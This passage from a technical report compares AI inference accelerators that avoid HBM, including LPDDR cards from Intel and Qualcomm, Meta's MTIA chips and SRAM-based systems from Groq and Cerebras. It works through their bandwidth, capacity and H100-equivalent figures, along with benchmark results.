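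The decision is modest evidence against GDDR in the largest data centres, because Nvidia judged that it could do without a design that avoided HBM, even though HBM was scarce. But Buck did not blame the memory, and the chip that replaced the design on the roadmap uses no HBM either. The replacement does a different job, so prefill stays on GPUs with HBM.

### Phone memory: Intel's Crescent Island

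LPDDR transfers data more slowly over each wire than GDDR, but it uses less power and fits more capacity into the same space. Intel chose it for Crescent Island, an inference GPU that the company renamed the D-Series in October 2026. The chip peaks at 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second and uses 350 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*.

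Crescent Island's bandwidth is 1.5 TB/s, close to that of the RTX PRO 6000. Intel achieves this with a wider memory bus. Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, reports a width of 1,280 bits, so each wire carries about 9.6 billion bits per second. The extra wires take up a lot of the die. HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* observed that the memory interface appears to run along three sides of the chip in Intel's published floor plan.

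Intel's own card has 160 GB of memory. Headlines about the chip usually give 480 GB, which is the maximum for versions that other manufacturers may build, according to *Crescent Island*, Intel's slides for the Hot Chips conference (Mohan and Jiang, 2026). Intel claims that one card can hold a model with 300 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 150 GB, which would leave only 10 GB on Intel's card for caches and everything else. At 8 bits, it would need one of the larger cards.

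A 480 GB card can store far more than it can read quickly. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3 70B takes up 35 GB, and the remaining space would hold about 28 conversations of 96,000 tokens each. To generate one token for every conversation, the chip would have to read about 475 GB, which takes 0.32 seconds, so each conversation would get about three tokens per second.

The large memory is more useful if most of those conversations are idle. AI agents often wait while a program runs or a search finishes, and their caches have to be kept until they resume. If four of the 28 conversations are active, the chip reads about 98 GB for each step and can produce up to 15 tokens per second for each. Intel markets the chip for this kind of work, with long contexts and many sessions open at once. HotHardware also describes it as optimised for prefill, which would suit its balance point of about 870 operations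 per byte, almost the same as the L40S's.

Intel was supplying samples of the D-Series to some customers in October 2026 (Kwon, 2026), and TechSpot (2026) expected it to become available in 2027.

### Qualcomm's AI200

Qualcomm's AI200 card carries 768 GB of LPDDR, more than two and a half times as much memory as a B300. At launch, Qualcomm (2025) said it had chosen LPDDR for its higher capacity and lower cost. Its earlier AI 100 Ultra card had 128 GB of an older LPDDR type and a bandwidth of only 548 GB per second, according to Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*.

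The AI200's bandwidth is surprisingly high for LPDDR. Qualcomm's AI200 product page lists 414 TB/s for a rack of 56 cards, or about 7.4 TB/s per card, which is close to a B300's bandwidth. The company's figures for the next model imply the same number. If the AI200's memory ran at the speed of Intel's, each card would need more than 6,000 data wires, more than an H100 has. Connecting that many wires to one processor on an ordinary board would be very hard, so each card probably divides its memory among several chips, as the AI 100 Ultra does.

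Whole racks make a fairer comparison:

| Rack | Accelerators | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm AI200 | 56 cards | 43 TB | 414 TB/s | 140 kW for the rack |
| Nvidia GB300 | 72 GPUs | 21 TB | 576 TB/s | 101 kW for the GPUs alone |

The AI200 rack has twice the memory and 72% of the bandwidth. Another Qualcomm page lists 38.6 TB of memory for the rack, which would narrow the memory gap slightly. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which needed two B300s, would fit on a single AI200 card with 268 GB to spare. At 16 GB per token, bandwidth would limit one user to about 460 tokens per second, if the software could read from all the card's memory at once.

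LPDDR doesn't always mean low bandwidth. A maker can increase bandwidth by adding memory channels, but these take up board space and processor area and use more power. Qualcomm's product page doesn't list an arithmetic rate for the AI200. Without one, nobody outside the company can work out the AI200's balance point or its value in H100e, and its prefill speed is unknown.

Qualcomm has also taken longer to reach customers than its marketing suggests. According to Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap at Investor Day 2026* (2026), the AI200 was still at the sample stage in mid-2026, and the first deployments were due later in the year. The main customer is Humain, a Saudi AI company that has committed to a 200-megawatt data centre with Qualcomm hardware. On 17 November 2026, Qualcomm announced that selected customers of the cloud company Cirrascale could evaluate the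 AI200 on their own workloads.

### Meta's MTIA chips

Meta used LPDDR accelerators in its own data centres well before Intel and Qualcomm announced theirs. Its MTIA chips (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) were first built for recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. These models store enormous tables of data about users and items but look up only a few entries per request, so they need a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic.

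The first MTIA, which Meta described in 2023, had 64 GB of LPDDR5. The second, MTIA 2i, has 128 GB with a bandwidth of 205 GB/s. Its dense 8-bit rate is 354 trillion operations per second, and its power limit is 90 watts. To make up for the slow DRAM, Meta gave the chip 256 MB of on-chip SRAM with a bandwidth of 2.7 TB/s. Software keeps the most frequently used data in SRAM and reads the rest from LPDDR.

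This works when requests reuse the same data. It works badly for decode in a large language model, whose weights are hundreds of times larger than the SRAM. With 70 GB of weights, MTIA 2i could produce at most three tokens per second for one user.

In March 2026 Meta presented the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, all of which have HBM stacks in the package, so only the first two MTIA generations are HBM-free. Meta designed the later of these four chips mainly for generative AI. It had already used LPDDR and still switched to HBM when its workload changed, which is stronger evidence of LPDDR's limits than a datasheet comparison, although MTIA 2i had less than 3% of the bandwidth that Qualcomm advertises for one AI200 card.

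### Doubts about these cards, and the makers' replies

The usual complaint about GDDR and LPDDR cards is that they are too slow at decode, which is fair for Intel's card if the model is dense or the user wants quick replies. Intel argues that many businesses care more about fitting a large model into a server they already own, and the D-Series needs only a standard slot and air cooling. Qualcomm emphasizes cost and output per watt. Its strongest claims, such as six times the bandwidth per watt of HBM, apply to later products that stack DRAM on top of the processor, not to the AI200.

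Neither Intel nor Qualcomm has an equivalent of NVLink. Intel connects its cards through PCIe switches, and Qualcomm uses a newer version of PCIe inside the rack and Ethernet between racks. This matters less when a model fits on one card, because it doesn't need to exchange data with another card for each token, and cards with this much memory can hold models that would fill several L40S cards. The largest models still don't fit on one card. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 800 GB of weights, slightly more than one AI200 can hold.

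Reliability is harder to judge. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks faster as the chip warms, so hot memory has to refresh more often and errors become more likely. A server card may run near its limit for years, while a phone is busy for minutes at a time. Makers usually solder LPDDR to the board, so when one chip fails the operator may have to replace an expensive card.

According to Mohan and Jiang, Intel's D-Series has error-correcting codes and parity checks (extra bits that reveal or repair a wrong value) and can isolate a fault in the memory system so that the rest of the chip keeps working. Qualcomm offers liquid cooling, which should keep the memory's temperature lower and steadier. Nvidia also uses LPDDR in its flagship racks, as the main memory of the Vera processors that run beside the GPUs.

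Meta's engineers reported in 2025 that errors in MTIA 2i's LPDDR memory were common enough for them to turn on error correction, even though this slowed the chip. They then ran it in production on a large scale. LPDDR can evidently work in a data centre, but error correction may take up part of its advertised bandwidth or capacity. MTIA 2i is a 90-watt chip, and nobody has yet published failure rates for hotter cards such as the D-Series or the AI200.

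### Parts and release status

All these products still need logic wafers, and both GDDR and LPDDR were in short supply in 2026. The table shows which wafers and memory each product uses and whether customers could get the product in early December 2026.

| Product | Logic process | Memory | HBM and interposer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | TSMC 5 nm family | GDDR6 | No | Released in 2023 |
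| RTX PRO 6000 Server | TSMC 5 nm family | GDDR7 | No | On sale |
| RTX 5090 | TSMC 5 nm family | GDDR7 | No | On sale for gaming |
| Rubin CPX | TSMC 3 nm (planned) | GDDR7 | No | Withdrawn in March 2026, no new date |
| Intel D-Series (Crescent Island) | Not given | LPDDR5X | No | Samples, with availability expected in 2027 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Not given | LPDDR5X | No | Evaluation by selected customers |
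| MTIA 1 and 2i | TSMC 7 nm and 5 nm | LPDDR5 | No | Meta's own use only |
| MTIA 300 to 500 | TSMC | HBM | Yes | Meta's own use, with later models still to come |

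## Chip specifications: designs that hold models in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras avoid the limits of board wiring by keeping the model in SRAM on the processor. SRAM takes up far more silicon than DRAM because an SRAM cell usually needs six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. But a designer can put many small blocks of SRAM beside the arithmetic units and read from all of them at once.

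SRAM takes up about half the silicon in Cerebras' wafer-sized chip and holds 44 GB. Xie and colleagues point out that this is only slightly more than the 36 GB in a single stack of HBM. But the wafer can read its whole memory in about two microseconds, while an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 GB. If weights and caches fill the H100's memory, it has to read all of it for every token.

### How Groq's processor works

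Groq calls its chip a language processing unit (LPU). The current version, Groq 3, has only about 500 MB of SRAM, so an operator has to spread a model's weights over many chips. The software splits each layer among the chips, which must then exchange results several times per layer. Because SRAM is so fast, these exchanges can easily take longer than the arithmetic, and much of Groq's design is meant to shorten them.

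On most processors, the time a step takes varies. It depends on whether the data the chip needs is in its caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and whether the chip correctly predicted which instructions would come next. Transfer times between chips also vary, because the sender and receiver have to confirm that the data is ready, and the data may then wait behind other traffic.

Groq left out the hardware that makes the timing of operations vary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, the chip has no caches and does not predict upcoming instructions or reorder them. Each operation therefore takes a known number of clock cycles, so the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, can plan the whole calculation before the first request arrives.

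In the 256-chip rack Nvidia describes, the compiler sets in advance what each chip calculates and when each piece of data crosses each link, down to the clock cycle. A chip sends a result as soon as it is ready, with no request or confirmation, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle when it arrives. Results travel in pieces of 320 bytes, so a transfer can begin long before the sender has finished the whole matrix.

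Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe a chip divided into strips of hardware that each do one job, such as storing data, multiplying matrices or rearranging numbers. Data flows sideways from strip to strip while instructions move up through each one.

During decode, each chip reads its weights from its own SRAM, so it never waits for DRAM to supply them. But a fixed schedule is best for work that is the same for every token, such as multiplying by the model's weights. It is less suited to attention, which reads a KV cache that differs between users and grows with every token.

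### Nvidia's deal with Groq

On 24 December 2025, Groq (2025) announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia. Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service running.

The announcement gave no price, but Patel and colleagues put it at $20 billion and say that Nvidia hired most of Groq's team. They argue that the deal works almost like an acquisition but is structured to avoid needing regulatory approval. In October 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reported that former employees were suing Groq's directors, alleging that the board handed Nvidia both the chip and its designers while keeping billions from other shareholders.

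Nvidia got a nearly finished product from its deal with Groq. Patel and colleagues say that Groq 3 contains no Nvidia design work, which helps explain how Nvidia could present a complete rack less than three months after the deal. Groq's first chip, which GlobalFoundries made on an old 14 nm process, had 230 MB of SRAM and performed 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Groq never shipped the second version because the links between chips could not reach their planned speed. Any Groq hardware installed before 2026 therefore used the first design, and each chip was worth only about 0.4 H100e.

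### The Groq 3 chip and the LPX rack

Nvidia sells Groq 3 in a rack called LPX:

| | One Groq 3 chip | LPX rack (256 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | about 500 MB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 150 TB/s | about 40,000 TB/s |
| 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | about 1,230 | 315,000 |
| H100e at 8 bits | 0.6 | 159 |

Samsung makes the chip on a 4 nm process. It is a single die, so it needs no interposer, and Nvidia can produce it without using any of its HBM, CoWoS capacity or TSMC wafers. Patel and colleagues conclude that LPX production adds to Nvidia's output without displacing its other chips. That may not last, because they expect a later version, the LP40, to move to TSMC and use a form of CoWoS.

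An LPX rack has a quarter of the 8-bit arithmetic throughput of a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, and less than 1% of its fast memory. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* reports that Groq 3 can't calculate with numbers smaller than 8 bits, so a model's weights take up twice as much memory as they would at 4 bits. A trillion-parameter model that would fill 1,000 chips at 4 bits per weight needs 2,000, or almost eight racks.

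Nvidia (2026) announced on 24 August that LPX was in full production. The cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it, and Groq plans to adopt it too. The production version has 16 chips per tray, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, while the rack Nvidia showed in March had eight. Both racks have 256 chips in total.

### How LPX and Rubin GPUs share each token

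A small model can run entirely on LPX. For large models, Nvidia pairs the LPX rack with Rubin GPUs, which have HBM, and the two kinds of chip can work together on every token.

The division follows the two main parts of each layer in a language model. Attention must read each user's KV cache, so it needs a lot of memory, and serving more users barely improves its efficiency. The feed-forward network then processes attention's output using fixed weights, which in a mixture-of-experts model are divided among the experts. It stores nothing about the user, and many users can share its weights.

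Nvidia therefore leaves attention on the GPUs and moves the feed-forward networks to LPX. The process works like this:

1. The Rubin GPUs read the prompt and store its KV cache in HBM.
2. To produce a token, the GPUs calculate attention for the first layer, reading the cache from HBM.
3. A small part of the model, called the router, chooses the experts that should process the token.
4. The GPUs send the intermediate result, a list of several thousand numbers, over Ethernet to the Groq chips that hold those experts.
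5. The Groq chips apply the experts' weights, which they read from SRAM, and send their results back.
6. The GPUs combine the results and begin the next layer. After the last layer, the model selects the token and the process starts again from step 2.

If the operator ran one batch at a time, each kind of chip would be idle while the other worked. Operators usually avoid this by splitting the users into groups, as Patel and colleagues describe. The GPUs calculate attention for one group while the Groq chips run the experts for another, and then the chips swap groups.

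Generating each token requires many small messages between the racks. If a model has 60 layers, with two trips between the racks per layer, and each trip takes two microseconds, the 120 trips would add 0.24 milliseconds per token. That would limit each user to about 4,200 tokens per second even if the chips computed instantly. The two-microsecond figure is an assumption, and a slower network would lower the limit in proportion.

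The main benefit is the time the GPUs save by not reading expert weights. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, each with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, would need 0.32 milliseconds to read all of it. That is almost a third of the time available per token if each user receives 1,000 tokens per second. The saving is smaller when only a few users are active, since the GPUs would then read only some of the experts. Moving the experts also frees HBM for caches, but only 500 GB of the rack's roughly 20.7 TB, or 2.4%.

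Nvidia lists two other ways to combine the racks. The GPUs can do only the prefill and pass the KV cache to LPX, which then runs the whole model for every output token. Or LPX can run a small draft model that predicts the next few tokens, while the large model on the GPUs checks them in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens that match its own predictions, so it can produce several tokens in about the time it normally takes to produce one.

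All three arrangements use GPUs with HBM, which complicates estimates of how much compute LPX adds. If HBM supply limits the number of Rubin racks, adding LPX lets some of those racks serve users faster, but a large model's attention still has to run on the GPUs. Patel and colleagues consider LPUs alone uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, although customers may pay a large premium for the speed. Nvidia doesn't recommend a fixed ratio of LPX to GPU racks, so demand for LPX racks can't be inferred from the number of Rubin racks sold.

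### Cerebras' wafer-sized processor

A lithography machine prints a chip design onto a wafer one rectangle at a time, and no rectangle can be larger than 858 square millimetres. Manufacturers normally print the same design many times and then cut the wafer into separate dies, but Cerebras leaves the dies joined. Its Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3) is a single processor of 46,225 square millimetres, made up of 84 identical die areas in a grid of 12 by 7. Wires cross the gaps where a saw would normally cut. TSMC makes the WSE-3 on its 5 nm process.

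Every wafer has defects, and one defect can ruin an ordinary large die. Cerebras deals with this by making the cores very small and including spares. According to Xie and colleagues, the wafer has 970,000 cores and Cerebras enables 900,000, so 7% of the cores can be faulty without the wafer missing its specification. For each batch of wafers, Cerebras also orders custom masks for the upper layers of wiring, which route signals around the faulty cores. The masks add cost, but nearly every wafer from TSMC ends up in a working machine.

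Each core has about 49 kilobytes of SRAM beside it. Together, these memories make up the wafer's 44 GB and provide 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth. Data can move between any two parts of the wafer without leaving the silicon, so the processor needs neither HBM nor CoWoS.

Cerebras had to develop its own packaging. The wafer uses about 25 kilowatts, as much as 35 H100s, and as it heats up it expands at a different enough rate from the circuit board beneath it to crack a conventional package. Cerebras designed a flexible connector and a cooling plate that can slide against the silicon, and it assembles the machines itself. In the CS-3, the system built around one WSE-3, the cooling water enters at about 21°C, while Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C. Data centres that host the CS-3 may therefore need chillers, which they could often do without for GPUs.

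The CS-3 avoids CoWoS, but it is evidently still not cheap or simple to build. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and the memory server beside it cost roughly $450,000 in total, including about $20,000 for the wafer. The power modules may cost nearly as much as the wafer.

### Two figures for the wafer's arithmetic

Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOP/s (125,000 trillion operations per second) for the WSE-3, a sparse figure that includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Xie and colleagues derive a dense rate of 15.6 petaFLOP/s, an eighth of the advertised figure. The dense rate is the relevant one for most models because few of their weights are zero.

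An older source supports the lower number. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives 7.5 petaFLOP/s for the previous wafer, the WSE-2. An increase to 15.6 petaFLOP/s is plausible for a new generation with about 6% more cores and a newer process, but 125 petaFLOP/s would be an almost 17-fold increase.

Estimates in H100e depend heavily on which figure is used. At 16-bit precision, one wafer equals 126 H100s by the advertised rate and 16 by the dense rate. At 8 bits, it equals only 8 by the dense rate, because the H100 doubles its speed at the lower precision and the WSE-3 does not. Using the advertised figure in an 8-bit total would count the wafer as 63 H100e and overstate Cerebras' contribution eightfold.

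Even by the dense figure, the WSE-3 uses a lot of silicon for the computing power it provides. A wafer has room for about 60 H100 dies. At the 50–85% yield Epoch AI gives for advanced logic, 30 to 51 of them would work. The same wafer made into a WSE-3 provides 8 H100e at 8 bits. Moving 5 nm wafers from GPUs to Cerebras would therefore reduce the world's total H100e, unless the GPUs lacked HBM or packaging.

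For a single user, though, the wafer outperforms an H100 by much more than its rating of 8 H100e implies. Memory bandwidth limits an H100 to 6.7 trillion operations per second in single-user decode, while the WSE-3 has enough bandwidth to run at its full dense rate, which is more than 2,000 times as high as the H100's limit. Real systems lose much of this advantage to communication and other delays, but the H100e rating is still a poor measure of how quickly the wafer can answer.

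### The link between wafers

A large model needs many wafers, and the connection between them is slow. Each WSE-3 can exchange data with other hardware at only 150 GB per second, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU can send over NVLink in one direction.

The shortage follows from how Cerebras makes the wafer. All 84 die areas must be identical for the wires to line up across the gaps. To add faster links at the edge, Cerebras would have to print the same link circuits in every die area, including those in the middle, where no cable could reach them. These circuits would take up space and interrupt the network that carries data between the cores.

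Filling a wafer's memory at 150 GB per second takes 0.29 seconds, which is too slow to load weights from outside for each token. Cerebras therefore has to keep the whole model in SRAM, split by layer across several wafers. Llama 3 70B, for example, runs on four. For each token, a wafer sends a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits. Transmitting it takes only 0.1 microseconds, while network latency adds about five microseconds.

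Splitting by layer keeps communication low, but a single user's token occupies only one wafer at a time. To keep all four wafers busy, the operator needs at least four groups of requests in progress, and each group needs SRAM for its caches. Xie and colleagues note that this works against the machine's main advantage, its speed with very few users.

Newer chip processes won't solve the memory problem. Cerebras' first wafer had 18 GB of SRAM, its second, made at 7 nm, had 40 GB, and its third, made at 5 nm, had 44 GB. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, and those made with the most common version of TSMC's 3 nm process are no smaller than those made at 5 nm. Cerebras could give SRAM more of the wafer, but only by removing arithmetic units. It plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in a later system, the CS-6, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot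 Chips 2026* (2026).

### The CS-4

In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers. The wafer is called the WSE-3 Turbo, but Xie and colleagues say that it is the same 5 nm design running at twice the clock speed:

| | CS-3 (one wafer) | CS-4, per wafer | CS-4 rack (three wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s | 130 PB/s |
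| Advertised (sparse) petaFLOP/s | 125 | 250 | 750 |
| Dense petaFLOP/s | 15.6 | 31 | 94 |
| Link to other machines | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power | 23–25 kW | 42–45 kW | 125–135 kW |

The dense figures for the CS-4 are based on the assumption that Cerebras still counts eight operations for each one the chip performs. Cerebras compares a whole CS-4 rack with a single CS-3, which makes most of the gains look sixfold, although they are twofold per wafer.

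Cerebras also claims that the CS-4 delivers up to ten times as much throughput per watt as the CS-3. The hardware can't account for this, because each wafer is twice as fast but uses almost twice as much power. Xie and colleagues expect at best a slight improvement in performance per watt. Part of the gain may come from running prefill on other machines, but Cerebras cites only internal benchmarks and projections for the figure.

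Cerebras says the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the weights of a 10-trillion-parameter model take up 5 TB, which would fill 114 wafers in 38 racks drawing about 5 megawatts. New direct links between wafers cut the delay to as little as two microseconds, so passing a token through all 114 would take about 0.23 milliseconds. A rate of 1,000 tokens per second allows one millisecond per token, so the claim is physically plausible. However, Cerebras extrapolated it from smaller tests, and an operator would need all 38 racks before serving the first user.

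Cerebras now promotes the CS-4 as a decode machine that works alongside chips with HBM, such as Amazon's Trainium. AMD (2026) announced in July that its Helios racks would work with Cerebras wafers as one inference system. Cerebras planned to install the racks in its data centres and offer the service through its cloud in the second half of the year. Unlike Groq 3, the wafers already run very large models on their own. Xie and colleagues report that the CS-3 serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though they expect customers to limit the model's context to 256,000 tokens instead of a million to save memory.

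### Corsair and HC1

The startup d-Matrix makes the Corsair card, which has 2 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s and up to 256 GB of LPDDR5, a type of phone memory. d-Matrix builds much of the arithmetic into the SRAM blocks so that weights barely move. The card's advertised 8-bit rate is 2,400 trillion operations per second, or 1.2 H100e. TSMC makes its eight small dies on a 6 nm process, and they sit in ordinary packages without a silicon interposer. Corsair therefore uses neither CoWoS nor the 3–5 nm wafers that flagship chips need. Sixty-four cards have 128 GB of SRAM, the same as an LPX rack. That is enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with 58 GB left for caches. A larger model can run from the LPDDR5, but decode then slows to the speed of that memory.

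Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds the weights of one model permanently into the chip. Its HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and doesn't load weights from memory. Taalas reports about 16,960 tokens per second at around 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Customers can make small adjustments with an adapter, a limited set of extra weights, but any larger change requires manufacturing a new chip. At the HC1's density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips, each with different weights and therefore its own design. AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) describes the technology as a way around HBM's limits on bandwidth and power. The technology makes most sense for a model that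 a company expects to use heavily for years. An H100e figure for the HC1 would mean little, because nobody could use its compute for anything but that one model.

### HBM-free systems still use DRAM

Keeping the weights in SRAM doesn't free a system from DRAM. Groq's and Cerebras' machines both have large amounts of DDR5, the ordinary memory of servers, and Corsair has LPDDR:

| System | SRAM | DRAM | DRAM for each GB of SRAM |
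|---|---|---|---|
| LPX rack | 128 GB | 12 TB DDR5 | 94 GB |
| CS-3 with its memory server | 44 GB | 6 TB DDR5 | 136 GB |
| Corsair card | 2 GB | up to 256 GB LPDDR5 | 128 GB |

In an LPX rack, much of the DDR5 connects to helper chips that link the Groq processors to the network and the host computer. Patel and colleagues say that each tray has two of these chips, with up to 256 GB each, or about 8 TB across the rack. Most of the remaining DDR5 probably connects to the host processors. The memory can hold draft models, or KV caches if LPX handles all of decode.

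The DDR5 memory is far too slow to replace SRAM. Each Groq chip connects to its helper chip at 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB per second, so all 256 chips together could read at most 3.2 TB/s from DDR5. That is slightly less than one H100 reads from its HBM. If LPX had to fetch long KV caches from DDR5 for every token, it would lose most of its speed.

Cerebras keeps idle KV caches in DDR5. Xie and colleagues describe a separate server with two AMD processors and 6 TB of memory beside each CS-3. When a coding agent pauses to run a program, the CS-3 can move the agent's cache to the server and use the SRAM for another user. A 16 GB cache, about the size of a 96,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B, would take at least 0.11 seconds to return over the wafer's link. A user might not notice one delay of that length, but the CS-3 couldn't repeat the transfer for every token.

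A Cerebras system can have more DRAM than a comparable GPU system has HBM. Five GB300 racks cost about as much as 24 CS-3 systems. The racks have about 100 TB of HBM, while the 24 memory servers for the CS-3s would hold 144 TB of DDR5. The racks also contain ordinary DRAM for their host processors, so Cerebras doesn't necessarily use more memory overall, but its costs still depend on DRAM prices. When those prices rose sharply from late 2025, Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the cost of parts for a CS-3 and its server from $350,000 to $450,000.

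## Benchmarks: how much useful work these chips do

Only tests on real models can show how much of a chip's datasheet speed users get. The results are easy to misread because the same machine can produce very different figures depending on how the tester sets it up.

### What a benchmark has to specify

An inference benchmark has to specify at least the model, its numerical precision, the length of the prompts and answers, the number of users served at once, and a limit on how long users may wait. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a change to a popular inference program that raised output by 141% in one test. The change also made the output arrive more evenly, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. It may therefore be worth making for an agent working overnight but not for a person waiting at a screen.

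AgentX is the newest part of InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Older InferenceX tests send separate requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. AgentX replays recorded sessions of coding agents, and in its runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the replay keeps the recorded pauses between turns, and the system under test has to generate answers of a set length even if the model would have stopped sooner. Otherwise, a system could score well by giving shorter answers.

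InferenceX tests each machine at many different loads and plots its total output against the speed each user gets. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's total output about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise either the high speed or the high total output, even though the same hardware can't deliver both at once.

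The trade-off also affects comparisons between chips. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB300 racks had 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user got 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each got 120. The GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. The amount of work equivalent to an H100's therefore depends on speed and load, and anyone converting between chips has to state what they assume for both.

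InferenceX is fairly transparent, since SemiAnalysis publishes its code, settings and results. It is not entirely independent of the industry, as SemiAnalysis thanks Nvidia for access to the GPUs it tests. The hardware list for AgentX's launch in August 2026 includes servers with Nvidia's RTX PRO cards but no SRAM machines, so Groq and Cerebras do not appear on the same curves.

### Graphics-memory cards in H100s

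*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, Oxford, 2026) provides the best basis for converting GDDR cards into H100 equivalents. Yang and Armour ran the same open models on an RTX PRO 6000 and a GH200, whose GPU is an H100 with 96 GB of slightly faster memory. Every model fitted on a single card. They kept a queue of requests waiting to keep each chip fully loaded, and measured the energy it used on seven sets of tasks.

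The GH200 used between 0.61 and 0.77 times as much energy as the RTX PRO for the same work, depending on the format of the weights. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the card's relative speed is:

relative speed = energy ratio × ( RTX PRO power ÷ GH200 power )

The paper's figures imply that the GH200's GPU and memory drew about 620 watts. The paper's estimates of annual electricity costs imply that the RTX PRO drew roughly 480 watts, but those estimates are rounded, so the true figure could be 10% higher or lower. Given these power figures, one RTX PRO did about 50–60% as much work per second as the GH200.

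This matches the datasheets, which give the card about half the H100's arithmetic rate and bandwidth. Counting an RTX PRO as 0.5 H100e is therefore roughly right for models that fit on one card. However, the RTX PRO used 30–64% more energy than the GH200 for the same work, even though it belongs to a newer generation.

The L40S is harder to convert to H100e. It counts as 0.37 H100e by peak arithmetic speed, but it performed closer to an H100 than that in Chen's single-user tests, because launch delays slowed the H100. The L40S would probably fall further behind on a busy server, where such delays matter less.

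*Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) measured how close the RTX PRO comes to its theoretical speed. While reading a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, one card sustained 489 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 49% of its peak. While generating output (decode), it used about 76% of its memory bandwidth with one user and 93% with 37. The bandwidth figures suggest that Nvidia's software for the card leaves little decode speed unused.

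### When the model needs several cards

Jiang and colleagues also split one copy of Llama 3.1 8B across different numbers of RTX PRO cards, which exchange data over PCIe. Tokens per dollar peaked with two cards. With eight, they were 22% lower than with one, and the cards spent half of each decode step exchanging results. Operators have little reason to split such a small model across eight cards, but they must split a model that is too large for one. The figure of 0.5 H100e is therefore probably too high for large models, though the study did not include an H100 for comparison.

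The study's main purpose was to test the Galaxy, a rival machine from the chip company Tenstorrent that also uses graphics memory. It has 32 small chips, each with 32 GB of GDDR6 and its own Ethernet links to its neighbours, so data doesn't have to pass through a host processor. Jiang and colleagues compared the Galaxy with a server of eight RTX PRO cards on three models, at two levels of precision and with contexts from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

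The Galaxy produced 1.07 to 2.24 times as many tokens per dollar as the RTX PRO server across all 36 configurations. Its advantage was largest for Llama 3.3 70B with 16-bit weights, because the RTX PRO server ran out of memory first. With contexts of 16,000 tokens, the server handled 32 requests at once, while the Galaxy handled 92. When the researchers slowed the Galaxy's links to ordinary network speeds, its throughput fell by 23–67% and it lost its cost advantage in every configuration.

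One of the authors works for Tenstorrent, and the energy comparison favours the company's Galaxy because its power reading covers only the supply to the processor cores and links, while the RTX PRO's covers the whole board, including memory. This has little effect on the cost comparison, since hardware accounts for more than 90% of the cost. The results show that slow links, as well as slow memory, hold back GDDR cards on large models. They don't show that a GDDR machine can beat an H100 or a B200, because the RTX PRO server, which the paper describes as high-end, has no HBM either.

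Prices are less certain than speeds. At the prices Jiang and colleagues list for single accelerators, $1,000 buys:

| Accelerator | Price | Memory per $1,000 | Bandwidth per $1,000 | Peak 8-bit rate per $1,000 (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 (GDDR) | $8,565 | 11.2 GB | 186 GB/s | 117 |
| L40S (GDDR) | about $7,500 | 6.4 GB | 115 GB/s | 98 |
| H100 (HBM) | about $27,500 | 2.9 GB | 122 GB/s | 72 |
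| B200 (HBM) | about $35,000 | 5.1 GB | 220 GB/s | 129 |

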